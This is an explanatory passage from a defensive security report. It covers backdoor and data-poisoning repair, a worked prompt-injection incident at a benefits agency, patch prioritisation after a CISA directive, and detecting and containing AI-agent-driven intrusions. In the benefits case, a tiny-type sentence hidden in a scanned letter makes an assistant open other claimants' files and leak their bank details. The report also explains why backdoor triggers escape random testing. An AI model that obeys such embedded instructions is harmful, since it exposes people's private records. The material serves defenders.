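This makes it risky for an agency to repair a model by deleting the poisoned examples it can find, adding thousands of good ones to dilute the rest, and retraining. If the remaining poisoned examples contain a trigger and the good examples look similar but lack it, the added examples may provide the contrast the model needs to learn the backdoor. Testing a suspect batch by training a model on it alone could also give a false all-clear, so the agency has to test the model trained on the full mixture.

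Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues used small language models, and the effect disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. Adding unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. They mixed the clean and poisoned data in one round of training. Souly and colleagues trained further on clean text after the poisoning, and found that this slowly weakened a backdoor. The two results are compatible, but an operator with incomplete records may not know which one applies. If a clean earlier model exists, starting again from it is the better choice.

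### A test for returning to service

A repaired system should pass a test that staff chose before they saw the results. If it completes 300 independent runs without a failure, staff can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, by the formula for reproducing a fault.

Whether a 1 per cent leak rate is good enough depends on the service. For an assistant that sends 500 letters a day, it could mean five leaks a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent, or one leak a day, takes about 1,500 test runs without a leak.

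Staff must not keep rerunning a failed test until the system passes. If a system fails in 1 per cent of trials, a team that runs up to ten sets of 300 trials has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a set with no failures. After a failure, staff should send the system back for repair and start the next test's count from zero.

More importantly, the result covers only inputs like those in the test. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in one ordinary letter in 100,000, a random sample of 300 letters has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in a letter at any time. Because testing more ordinary letters barely helps, it is much more effective to limit what the system can do if the backdoor is triggered. The operator can test those limits without knowing the phrase.

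Before an AI system returns to service, the operator should be able to confirm that:

- staff have replaced every key that the attacker could have reached
- the restored files match their stored hashes, or the supplier has confirmed the version
- the original attack, and many reworded versions of it, fail in the agreed number of runs
- the system still does its ordinary work to the usual standard
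- a named person has approved the return, set a period of closer monitoring and written down what would end it.

OWASP goes further and recommends a complete audit of the restored model's behaviour and continued attempts to attack it. This suits an organisation that runs its own model, but is probably too much for a small agency that rents one. The Coalition prefers a gradual return to service, with leaders approving the key stages. Microsoft adds varied test inputs and explicit criteria for ending the monitoring after each stage. The benefits agency can combine the Coalition's and Microsoft's approaches.

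### The benefits letter, from alert to return

At 9.40 on a Monday, a caseworker opens a claimant's file to take a phone call and finds that the last reply contained five other people's bank details. This meets the trigger in the assistant's containment plan, so she calls the head of correspondence, who owns the system.

By 9.55 the head of correspondence has set the assistant to save every reply as a draft and has switched off record look-up. Saving replies as drafts would be enough to stop the leak, but the assistant would keep opening strangers' files, and nobody yet knows why. The assistant can still search the policy manual. Caseworkers start answering letters by hand, beginning with those about stopped payments.

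The security team copies the letter, the prompt, the tool calls, the settings and the manual's index, and asks the supplier to preserve its logs. The tool calls show that the assistant opened six records while handling a letter about one claim. The scanned text of that letter contains the hidden sentence in tiny type.

A search of stored letters finds the same sentence in 60 of them, all from the past three weeks. Two of the replies exposed the records of 11 people in total. The agency can't recall those two replies, so its lawyers start work on notifying the people affected.

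By early afternoon the team has compared the database's log with the assistant's. Every request matches, so nobody seems to have used the assistant's key separately. The team replaces the key anyway, since this takes only a few minutes and record look-up is already off. It also checks for signs of a network intruder and finds none.

On Tuesday, investigators give an isolated copy of the system, loaded with invented records, the letter with and without the hidden sentence. Only the version with the sentence causes leaks, so they now know the cause. They also know that the agency's known-good copy from 2 November has the same weakness. They add a filter for tiny text as an extra obstacle, although an attacker could easily use larger type or word the instruction differently.

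The main repair takes until the following Monday. Ordinary software now gives the assistant a key to one claimant's file at a time. Replies go only to the address already on file, so that someone writing in another person's name can't have that person's details sent to a new address.

The agency tests the repair on Tuesday with 300 letters containing hidden instructions in different wordings, sizes and languages. In seven runs the assistant tries to open another claimant's file, and the software blocks it each time. The model is as susceptible to hidden instructions as before, but no record leaks. The blocked attempts are stronger evidence that the repair works than the runs with no attempt, because the software applies the same fixed rule however the attacker words the letter. The assistant also handles 191 of its 200 weekly test letters correctly, close to its usual 96 per cent.

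The assistant gets record look-up back on Wednesday, after seven working days without it, and a caseworker checks every reply. Staff writing replies themselves have answered 300 letters a day, 200 fewer than arrive, so 1,400 are waiting. If writing a reply takes ten minutes and checking one takes two, the same staff can check all 500 of the assistant's daily replies and still write about 200 themselves, which would clear the backlog in another seven working days.

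After six working days, caseworkers have checked 3,000 replies without finding a stranger's details. That puts the leak rate below about 0.1 per cent for replies to letters from real people, provided the caseworkers would have noticed a leak. To test whether they would, the security team has added 20 faulty drafts to the replies being checked and blocked them from being sent. The caseworkers catch 19 and miss one with a single wrong digit in an account number, so the agency adds an automatic check for that error.

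The head of correspondence then again lets routine replies go out without review, except for 50 chosen at random each day. The closer monitoring will end after four weeks if nobody finds a leak and the software has not granted access to a second claimant's file. A single failure will return the assistant to draft mode the same day.

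## Reducing exposure and patching before automated attackers arrive

The benefits agency had time to find the hidden sentence and repair its assistant. A water utility facing an AI-driven intrusion may have less than three hours before the attacker gains administrator privileges, so most of its defences have to be in place before the intrusion begins.

Skilled human attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Everyone else mainly faced automated scanners that ran the same checks on every network. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that AI agents remove this limit (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). He says computing time is cheap enough for an agent framework to search an organisation's custom applications, forgotten web addresses, old code and archived copies of its website.

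Suppose a utility has 40 possible weak points, and only one of them leads into its network. A human intruder with time to try five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it, while an automated framework tries all 40. It used to be reasonable to secure the main website first and leave an old test server until staff had time, but if the test server connects to the same network, it is now just as urgent. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach down to the functions that people need for their jobs. He doubts that better alarms will be enough, because managers can take an hour to decide whether to switch off a working system, even if the alert arrives in seconds.

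### What each exposure measure blocks

In its alert of 30 November, CISA asks organisations to patch promptly and to take four other measures to reduce their exposure. Each of the four interrupts a different step of the intrusion at the utility.

Attackers start by looking for systems they can reach from the internet, so CISA wants operators to expose fewer of them. The utility can switch off the test server and put its remote-access tools behind a single gateway. Attackers will then concentrate on the gateway, so the utility has to patch it first.

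Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication stops an attacker from logging in with only a stolen password, because staff must also use a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, that works only with the genuine site. A code sent by text message isn't phishing-resistant, because a fake login page can trick someone into entering it. CISA also wants organisations to remove older login methods, because any that still accept a password alone let an attacker avoid the key. These measures don't protect against flaws that let an attacker in without logging in. They also don't protect against the use of stolen application identities, as in the ConnectWise attacks, because applications don't use hardware keys to log in.

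Least privilege limits what an attacker can do after getting in. CISA says that public-facing equipment and the accounts that programs use, in particular, should be able to reach only the internal resources they need. If the utility's gateway can reach the work-order system but not the server that stores everyone's passwords, an agent that takes over the gateway can collect much less.

Segmentation divides a network so that traffic can cross only at controlled points. It blocks the attacker's last step, from office computers to the pumps. One forgotten connection can let an attacker bypass it, and automated attack frameworks are good at finding such connections, so the utility should test the boundary from the inside instead of trusting the network diagram.

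If each of the four measures stopped half of all intrusions, and they failed independently, only one intrusion in 16 would get through. But real failures are often linked. For example, an administrator's account that works on every machine defeats both least privilege and segmentation, so restricting such accounts is a good first step.

### How federal agencies decide what to patch first

No large organisation can install every security update at once. On 10 June 2026, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 26-04* set compulsory priorities for installing them at US federal civilian agencies. The directive exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, it binds contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review.

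CISA's directive BOD 26-04 does not bind states, cities or private utilities, but a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, a defence-technology association, encouraged them to adopt it. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, posted a summary for utilities the next day, *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026).

The directive asks four questions about each flaw on each system:

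- Can outsiders reach the system from a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its public list of flaws that attackers have targeted?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every catalogued software flaw. Only the agency running the affected system can answer the first, so it needs an up-to-date list of which of its systems are on the internet.

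*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates work on software flaws, sets out the 16 possible combinations of answers. If at least three answers point towards danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. It never has more than 14 days to fix a flaw on the exploited list. Other flaws must be fixed within 14 or 60 days, or can wait until the system's next scheduled upgrade.

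Here is how three imagined flaws at the water utility would rank if it followed the directive voluntarily:

| Flaw | Exposed? | In the exploited list? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway runs an outsider's commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Billing website reveals some customers' addresses | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
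| Internal archive server can be taken over if an employee opens a doctored file | No | No | No | Total | Next scheduled upgrade |

The archive flaw would do more damage than the billing flaw, but it comes last because an outsider can't reach it directly. If CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws, the utility would have 14 days to fix it. Taking the billing site off the internet would extend that site's deadline to 60 days, but taking the gateway off wouldn't change the gateway's deadline, because attackers are already using its flaw and may have got in.

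The archive server's low rank is based on the assumption that intruders stay outside the network. An agent that has already taken over an office computer could also try to exploit the archive flaw, so an operator that postpones such repairs is relying on its network segmentation. The assessment of whether an attack can be automated may also become outdated quickly. If agents learn to exploit a flaw that once required a skilled person, the repair deadline for an exposed system that attackers could take over completely drops from 14 days to three.

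For the gateway, a patch is not enough, because it closes the hole without removing anyone who has already come through. The directive requires a "forensic triage" to look for signs of compromise. Inside Privacy summarises CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when CISA lists the flaw:

1. Within 2 hours, staff decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team and set up communications that don't depend on systems an intruder may control.
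2. Between 2 and 24 hours, they copy evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, and then install the patch.
3. Between 6 and 24 hours, they start containment, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder too early.
4. On the second day, they look for stolen data, misused accounts and movement to other machines.
5. By 72 hours, they report what they found and what should happen next.

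Agencies should follow CERT/CC's table, which does not require triage for flaws that are neither exposed nor automatable. Tenable, which sells tools for managing software flaws, calls for triage more broadly in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), for every listed flaw that gives an attacker total control.

### What changed from the earlier directive

The previous order, BOD 22-01 of 2021, relied only on the list of exploited flaws. Agencies had two weeks to fix a recent flaw on the list and six months to fix an older one, wherever the affected system was. They could not postpone low-risk repairs, and they did not have to check for intruders. The new directive also replaces a 2019 order on internet-facing systems.

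Organisations were falling behind under the old approach. According to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to fix one fully was 43 days. When CISA tried the new rules at one large civilian agency, only 1 per cent of the flaws needed fixing in three days and over 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single agency. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would still have to fix 1,000 of them in three days.

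The full deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objects that the directive ignores flaws that have no patch and flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The objection about missing patches is fair, since agencies with serious difficulties have to contact CISA. The objection about unlisted flaws is only partly right, because an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline even if CISA hasn't listed it.

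IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans for exposed systems. The directive ordered them to lift those blocks immediately.

### The PHP race of October 2026

Fast patching was tested four months later in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several bugs in the language in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, working with AI, turned two of the bugs, together called PHP2Shell, into working attacks that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the large web hosts then spent months preparing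 fixes in secret.

Rumours that the attacks had leaked spread before the public release, along with reports of sites going into maintenance mode (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). In one report, the security company Malwarebytes explained that owners might have closed their sites as a precaution, after warnings to consider going offline until they could patch. The emergency fixes came out on 21 October. CISA urged everyone to install them at once and said it had not yet seen any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*).

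Amazon searched old records from its decoy servers, which exist to attract attackers, and found that someone had already tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, so even immediate patching would have been too late to protect against it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

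By the morning of 26 October, decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Most addresses were only probing, but 171 had begun sending malicious code. Researchers could confirm 35 break-ins, all on decoys that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had configured to make the attack easier. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

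CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that evening and gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to address them. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that CISA counts failed attempts as "active exploitation", so the listing did not mean that any attack had succeeded. The listing came five days after the fixes, so an agency that waited for it would have left its websites vulnerable for most of the week in which attackers were experimenting.

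### Was it an overreaction?

The feared wave of break-ins didn't come. On 27 October, Hunt (2026) wrote in *Weekly Update 527* that it had taken days to find even one breach reliably tied to the flaws. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

Hunt rejects fast patching as an explanation. The internet has a huge number of neglected sites that nobody rushed to patch, and he argues that attackers would have broken into those if the flaws had been easy to use. His argument is strong but not conclusive. Large hosts had the fixes early and may have protected many neglected sites without their owners doing anything. Quiet break-ins could also take months to be discovered.

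The difficulty of the attack probably mattered most. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria found that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work. That protection may not last. The bugs had also looked harmless in 2024, but the security company Trail of Bits has built an attack that its chief executive says works against ordinary production servers with standard defences on. The company has not released it.

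On 21 October, an operator knew only that outsiders might be able to take over its web server and that a patch existed. That was enough to justify an evening of maintenance. The case for keeping a site offline for days was much weaker, particularly once the patch was available.

### When an operator can't patch at once

Sometimes no patch exists, or installing one would break a program that the service needs. Industrial equipment may have to wait for a planned shutdown to be patched. CISA's alert advises operators in these cases to consider removing the system or using compensating controls, meaning other measures that reduce the risk.

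The surest substitute for patching a system is to take it off the internet. If people need it online, the operator can allow connections only from known addresses, switch off the faulty feature, or cut the system's links to the rest of the network. PHP runs inside many old routers and storage devices that may never get an update. Sanabria considers these low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, and he would patch public websites first.

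Switching off a feature is less dependable than installing an update. Before the PHP fixes came out, a developer suggested two changes to server settings as a way to lower the risk for a few hours. One of PHP's core developers warned that only an update would fix the problem. One of the changes also blocked file uploads, so a benefits agency that made it would have stopped claimants from sending in documents.

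Each substitute for a patch needs an owner and an end date, or a measure meant to last a few hours can easily stay in place for a year. If attackers were already using the flaw, staff should also check for intruders when they install the patch.

### The objection from small operators

A small town may have only one person to run all its IT. It seems unrealistic to expect that person to answer four questions about every flaw on every machine and to be ready for a forensic investigation over a weekend. Alspach (2026) noted in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the speed of response to the PHP flaws might vary a lot with an organisation's size. Tenable, which sells products in this area, says that ranking flaws by hand doesn't scale.

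The objection is right about the deadlines but less so about the ranking, which an overstretched person can use to decide what to leave alone. Suppose the town has 400 unpatched flaws in the same proportions as CISA's trial agency. About four would need fixing within three days, around 150 within 14 or 60 days, and more than 240 could wait for an upgrade. A town with older equipment and more of it exposed would have a larger share of urgent flaws.

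Reducing exposure also takes less work than patching indefinitely. Switching off an unused remote-access server takes an afternoon, and nobody has to patch it again. Phishing-resistant keys cost money, but a town could start with the few people who have administrator accounts. Segmentation and a full review of permissions require skills that the town probably has to pay for.

A town can also buy help by moving its website to a large host, and customers of the big hosts were in a good position when the PHP news broke. But the town then depends on its supplier's security, and the ConnectWise attackers reached their victims through that kind of company. Suppliers can also be short of resources. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

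Lawyers at Wiley Rein warn that people may mistake the federal timetable for a standard that every organisation has to meet. A small operator would do better to write down deadlines it can keep, such as three days for the gateway and a month for other exposed systems, and to name who will disconnect any system that can't be patched in time.

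## Detecting and stopping an AI-driven intrusion

An intruder may still get into a water utility that has patched its gateway and reduced what outsiders can reach, for example through an unknown flaw or a supplier's stolen identity. Staff then have to notice the intruder and cut off access before the intruder controls the network. In the fast cases, intruders gained control in less than three hours.

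### Signs of an AI agent at work

An AI agent can work as fast as a scanning program and learn from failure like a human intruder. It can read an error message, change its request and try again within seconds. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common features of AI-driven attacks.

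The FBI lists sudden bursts of traffic and new accounts created within seconds as signs of an ARTEX intrusion. Its first alert on the framework, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026), describes traffic noisy enough to set off alarms but too fast to leave defenders much time for a coordinated response. CISA tells organisations to watch for disabled security tools and for outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system sending it.

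At the water utility, these signs might look like this:

| Sign | What staff would see | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of traffic | Thousands of requests to the billing website in a few minutes, spread over many of its functions | A scheduled security scan |
| Quickly altered retries | A request fails and a slightly different one arrives a second later, over and over | A customer's faulty app |
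| Instant use of new credentials | An account logs in seconds after someone opens the file that holds its password | An administrator's script |
| Accounts created within seconds | Five new accounts appear almost at once | The personnel office adding a group of new staff |
| Disabled security tools | One machine's protective software stops reporting | A failed update |
| Unusual outbound traffic | The gateway, which normally answers requests, contacts an unfamiliar server | A new backup service |

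Any of these signs can appear on an ordinary day, so several together are much stronger evidence than one alone. The FBI gave no count of incidents, as The Hacker News noted. Without a count, operators can't tell how often each sign appears in a real attack or how often it is a false alarm.

Waiting for a combination of signs delays the alert. *React2Shell Reflections*, by the detection-software vendor Darktrace, describes a break-in through a web application. The victim's server began connecting to the outside address the attack had come from, which is suspicious because web servers mostly receive connections. Darktrace's alert still came about 90 minutes after the first signs, because the software needed enough evidence to rule out normal traffic.

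The November alert also reports that ARTEX agents checked which Windows machines lacked a particular brand of protective software. Unprotected machines are therefore likely next targets, and they have no automatic defence. Where the software was present, it blocked some of the attackers' attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage everyone's logins. The FBI does not say how many attempts were blocked, but the blocks show that ordinary automatic protection can stop some of an agent's moves.

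### Why names and addresses age quickly

The word "artex" sometimes appears in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. Searching for it takes almost no effort and will catch careless attackers. Other attackers change the label after first surveying a target, and the FBI has seen harmless-sounding words such as "authorized" and "security-scan" in these labels.

The December notice also lists 102 internet addresses that attackers have used. Many attackers rent cloud servers, and when they give up an address, the cloud company may assign it to a harmless customer. The FBI therefore advises staff to check an address against current traffic or other intelligence before blocking it. Half of the ARTEX consoles that Intezer counted stayed reachable for no more than about eight days. If attack addresses lasted only that long, most would be out of date within weeks.

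The list is more useful for checking for past intrusions. The utility can search its October and November logs for the 102 addresses, and a match near the time attackers were using that address is a good reason to investigate. Finding no match means little, because attackers can use addresses that aren't on the list.

Behaviour is harder for attackers to change because their advantage depends on it. The FBI recorded ARTEX making more than 500 requests in search of hidden folders on a website. An agent that waited a minute between requests to avoid notice would need over eight hours to make 500, which gives staff time to respond. Attackers can partly get around this by spreading requests over many addresses, so the utility should also count requests by account and by target. In a 2024 advisory, CISA repeated its earlier advice to rely mainly on behaviour.

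### What software may do without asking

The FBI wants core containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to run automatically when an alert goes off, with security staff reviewing them afterwards.

Yet in the same notice, the FBI calls for human approval before an organisation's own AI tools take sensitive actions. Any internal system that reads untrusted outside text, such as emails or invoices, must not be able to make payments, change records or alter system settings until a person has validated the action. The FBI wants this enforced by the system's design, not by an instruction to the model.

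The two recommendations are compatible because the actions carry different risks. Revoking a password removes the holder's access, and staff can issue another within minutes, whereas a payment to a thief's bank account may be impossible to recover. The decisions are also made differently. In the first case, software follows a rule that people wrote in advance, such as "isolate an office computer if it tries 50 accounts in a minute", while in the second, a model decides what to do after reading text that an attacker may have written.

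Taken literally, though, the recommendations conflict. Isolating a computer changes a system setting, and detection software reads traffic that comes from attackers. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide from its campaign on automated attacks, suggests a way to reconcile them, in which people make the choices beforehand and remain responsible for the automatic actions. On this reading, approving the rule counts as the human validation. That is reasonable for a fixed rule based on counts and times, because staff can test its effects. It would be hard to justify for a language model that reads the logs and devises its own response, because nobody can approve a response in advance without knowing what it will be.

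### Where the time goes

In an invented timeline, the software raises an alert 30 minutes after the attacker first targets the utility. The alert waits 45 minutes in a queue, an analyst takes 40 minutes to assess it, approval takes 60 and the containment action takes 15. Containment is complete after 190 minutes, ten minutes after a three-hour intrusion would have finished.

| Stage | Approval needed | Pre-authorised | Automatic |
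|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes | 30 | 30 |
| Queue | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Assessment | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Approval | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 130 | 31 |

Pre-authorisation lets a named person on duty take certain steps at once, which saves an hour during the day and far more at night. Automatic action saves another 99 minutes, and the analyst still assesses the alert afterwards. Moving alerts with two or more of the signs to the front of the queue requires no new software and cuts the pre-authorised response from 130 minutes to 85.

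Defenders may have less than three hours, because attackers can do serious damage before they have administrator privileges. The FBI's guide quotes 2025 figures from two security firms. In one firm's cases, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the other's, the fastest quarter of intrusions got to data theft in 72 minutes. These cases predate ARTEX, so slow approvals were already a problem.

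If an intruder gets into a first machine at the utility at minute 20 of the timeline, an average intruder would move to another machine at minute 49, and a fast one would be stealing data by minute 92. Containment at minute 130 would protect the administrator accounts but might come too late to prevent the data theft. Automatic containment at minute 31 would come before both the move and the theft.

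These times all depend on how quickly the alert arrives. If the alert takes 90 minutes, as in Darktrace's case, each total rises by an hour. Automatic containment then happens at minute 91, and the pre-authorised response takes 190 minutes, as long as the original procedure took with the faster alert. A fast response gains little if the alert is late, so an operator that automates its response should measure how long its alerts take.

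### What wrong decisions cost

Automatic containment will sometimes isolate the wrong machine. If a hypothetical organisation's software isolates 400 machines a month and is wrong about 3 per cent of them, it causes 12 needless outages. If each outage takes one office computer off the network for 40 minutes, the total is eight hours of disrupted work a month, which is a small loss in exchange for stopping real intrusions. But if one of the 12 machines is the server that runs the billing website, thousands of customers may be unable to pay.

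A simple comparison helps to set the limits. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *L* the extra harm an intruder would do while staff decide, and *C* the cost of a needless outage. Acting automatically is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If 97 per cent of alerts are correct, automatic isolation is worthwhile when the expected harm from waiting is more than about 3 per cent of the cost of an outage. If only 40 per cent are correct, that harm must be at least one and a half times the cost. This assumes that staff would isolate the machine anyway after confirming an attack, so a correct automatic decision only makes the outage start sooner.

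An error rate of 3 per cent may be hard to achieve, because real intrusions are rare in most organisations. If only 3 per cent of 400 isolations in a month were wrong, the other 388 would be real cases, which is more plausible for a security company with many clients than for one utility. Suppose a utility has 2,000 machines and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. That produces two false alarms a day, or 60 in a month. If there are also two real compromises that month and the software catches both, 60 of the 62 isolations are wrong.

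The utility can reduce false alarms by requiring two signs from the same machine, and by giving the software a schedule of approved scans and administrators' scripts. But the software will then miss an intrusion that shows only one sign, and an attacker who takes over an approved script may escape notice. The utility should first run each rule for a few weeks in a mode that only reports what the software would have done.

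Attackers might also trigger a rule on purpose to make the utility shut down its own systems. A cap on automatic isolation limits the damage. For example, the software might isolate up to five office computers in an hour, then call the person on duty before isolating a sixth. The cap could slow the defence during a real intrusion, so that person needs authority to lift it at once.

### Which actions need approval

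The FBI's guide sorts decisions into three groups: protections that act on their own, steps that the responder on duty may take on standing authority, and actions that could interrupt an essential service. The last group stays with the person who has authority over the service. For the utility, the division might look like this:

| Action | Reversibility | Harm if wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
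| Limit repeated requests from one address | Ends by itself after an hour | A few customers have to wait | Automatic |
| End an employee's open sessions | The employee logs in again | A few minutes' work | Automatic |
| Revoke an ordinary employee's password | Staff issue a new one | Up to an hour's work | Automatic |
| Isolate an office computer | Staff reconnect it after a check | One person's work | Automatic, up to the hourly cap |
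| Disable an administrator's account | Quick, if a second administrator can log in | Urgent repairs may stop | Pre-authorised |
| Cut a supplier's remote connection | Quick | Maintenance stops | Pre-authorised |
| Replace a key that several programs share | Slow, because every program needs the new key | Billing may fail | Pre-authorised if staff have tested it; otherwise approval |
| Take the billing website offline | Quick, but customers notice at once | Thousands can't pay | Approval by the service owner |
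| Disconnect or stop pump controls | Needs safety checks before restart | Loss of water or physical danger | Approval, together with the plant's operators |
| Erase and rebuild a server | Impossible to reverse fully | Loss of evidence and recent data | Approval, after staff copy the evidence |

The same action can belong in different rows for different machines. An office computer that runs the software for ordering water-treatment chemicals should not be in the automatic group, and staff will learn this only if they check what depends on each machine. The FBI wants organisations to map these dependencies.

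Under the guide, the service owner should speed up approval by writing down in advance the conditions for taking a service offline, such as confirmed attacker control of its systems, data theft in progress or a risk to safety. The owner should also name a substitute. During an intrusion, the person on call then only has to decide whether one of those conditions has been met.

The FBI notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial systems. The utility could keep its pumps running but accept control connections only from the control room.

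Every automatic action also needs a plan for ending it. The guide recommends setting a time for review and deciding which protections may lapse and which stay until someone confirms that the danger has passed. For example, a limit on requests can safely expire after an hour, but a revoked password should stay revoked even if nobody looks at the alert over the weekend.

CISA asks operators to name the people who may take pre-approved containment steps, and to test those steps. Its alert lists four situations that playbooks for these attacks should cover: an attack on an internet-facing system, a stolen identity, misuse of the permissions on an API (an interface through which programs exchange data), and exposed passwords or keys. The utility could plan a first step for each: isolate the gateway, end the stolen identity's access, restrict the API to known callers, and replace the exposed key.

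### Confirming that the intruder has lost access

Disabling an account may leave the intruder logged in, because many applications check the password only at login and then keep the session open for hours. Staff have to block new logins, end open sessions, revoke tokens, and remove any authentication device the attacker added. These steps may involve different systems, and at a small utility an outside provider may control some of those systems.

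The FBI suggests a test with a practice account. Someone logs in, a responder disables the account, and both check whether the open session has ended. Other users should notice nothing. Many supplier contracts don't specify whether disabling an account ends its open sessions, but an operator can find out with this test in an afternoon.

Accounts that programs use need the same check. The FBI found that attackers had added their own credentials to applications that victims already trusted. Replacing only the stolen credentials leaves the added ones working. The December notice recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only one task. The short lifetime helps only if the attacker can't request a new token, which is a reason to revoke the underlying identity too.

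The guide recommends that organisations decide in advance which signs justify disabling an account immediately, such as an employee reporting a verification prompt that they did not start. That is a good trigger because someone else probably has the password, and if staff are wrong, the employee only has to log in again. After containing the account, staff check where else it logged in and what it changed.

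### Collecting evidence at the same speed

An attack that generates many log entries can overwrite the ones that show how the attacker got in. For example, a gateway that stores its latest 100,000 log entries and normally writes 5,000 a day holds 20 days of history. An AI agent sending 50 requests a second would replace all of that history in about 33 minutes. This is one reason CISA wants operators to send logs to a separate system that staff monitor and protect from tampering. The FBI recommends keeping login and administrative records for at least 90 days.

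Isolating a machine leaves its working memory intact, and that memory may hold keys that were in use and programs the attacker never saved to disk. The isolation rule has to leave one connection open to the evidence server, or staff will need to walk to each machine with a storage drive to copy the memory.

CISA asks teams to practise collecting four kinds of evidence: memory captures, files, disk images (complete copies of a disk) and support bundles. A support bundle is a package of logs and settings that a device produces for its manufacturer's technicians. Support bundles matter most for gateways and similar equipment, because staff often can't install their own forensic tools on these devices.

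The size of the evidence affects the order in which to copy it. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 64 gigabytes of memory takes about nine minutes to copy, while a two-terabyte disk takes nearly four and a half hours. A sensible script saves memory, recent logs and a support bundle first. If the machine is already isolated, the disk image can wait. Some cloud systems automatically delete and replace a faulty server, so the utility should have the software save a copy first.

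The federal patching timetable allows 24 hours for copying memory, which may be enough when staff suspect an old break-in. During an active intrusion, automatic collection should start at the same time as isolation. If the two conflict, stopping the intruder comes first, because the attacker could reach the domain controller while memory is being copied.

### Why defenders can't use agents as attackers do

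Operators can use AI agents to defend against AI attackers, but the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) argues that the two sides are in different positions. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins it with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

According to Martin, Chismon argues that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, for two main reasons. First, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when the malicious program runs or contacts the attacker's server, and it can keep trying until then. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. Second, a failed attack has usually wasted only the attacker's time, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch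 or firewall rule can cut off the whole staff.

That conclusion seems to contradict the FBI's call for automatic containment, but the argument is strongest for open-ended work, such as redesigning a firewall or patching a server that many programs depend on. It is weaker for revoking a password, because staff can check at once whether the password still works, and a mistake affects one person. The intruder may still be present after the password is revoked, so people still have to decide when the incident is over.

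Judging automation by the five criteria Chismon proposes (reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility) leads to a similar division. A fixed rule that isolates one office computer does well on all five, while an agent with permission to reconfigure the utility's network does badly on most, even if it is usually right. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) draws three conditions from the NCSC's post: the tool advises a person, it works on a limited set of systems, and staff can easily undo the result if it is wrong.

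Britain is nevertheless building defensive agents through a project called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines some agents looking for weaknesses and others defending against them, sometimes without human intervention. Chismon acknowledged that making such actions safe enough is an unsolved problem, and told organisations not to wait for a solution.

### What AI can do for the security team now

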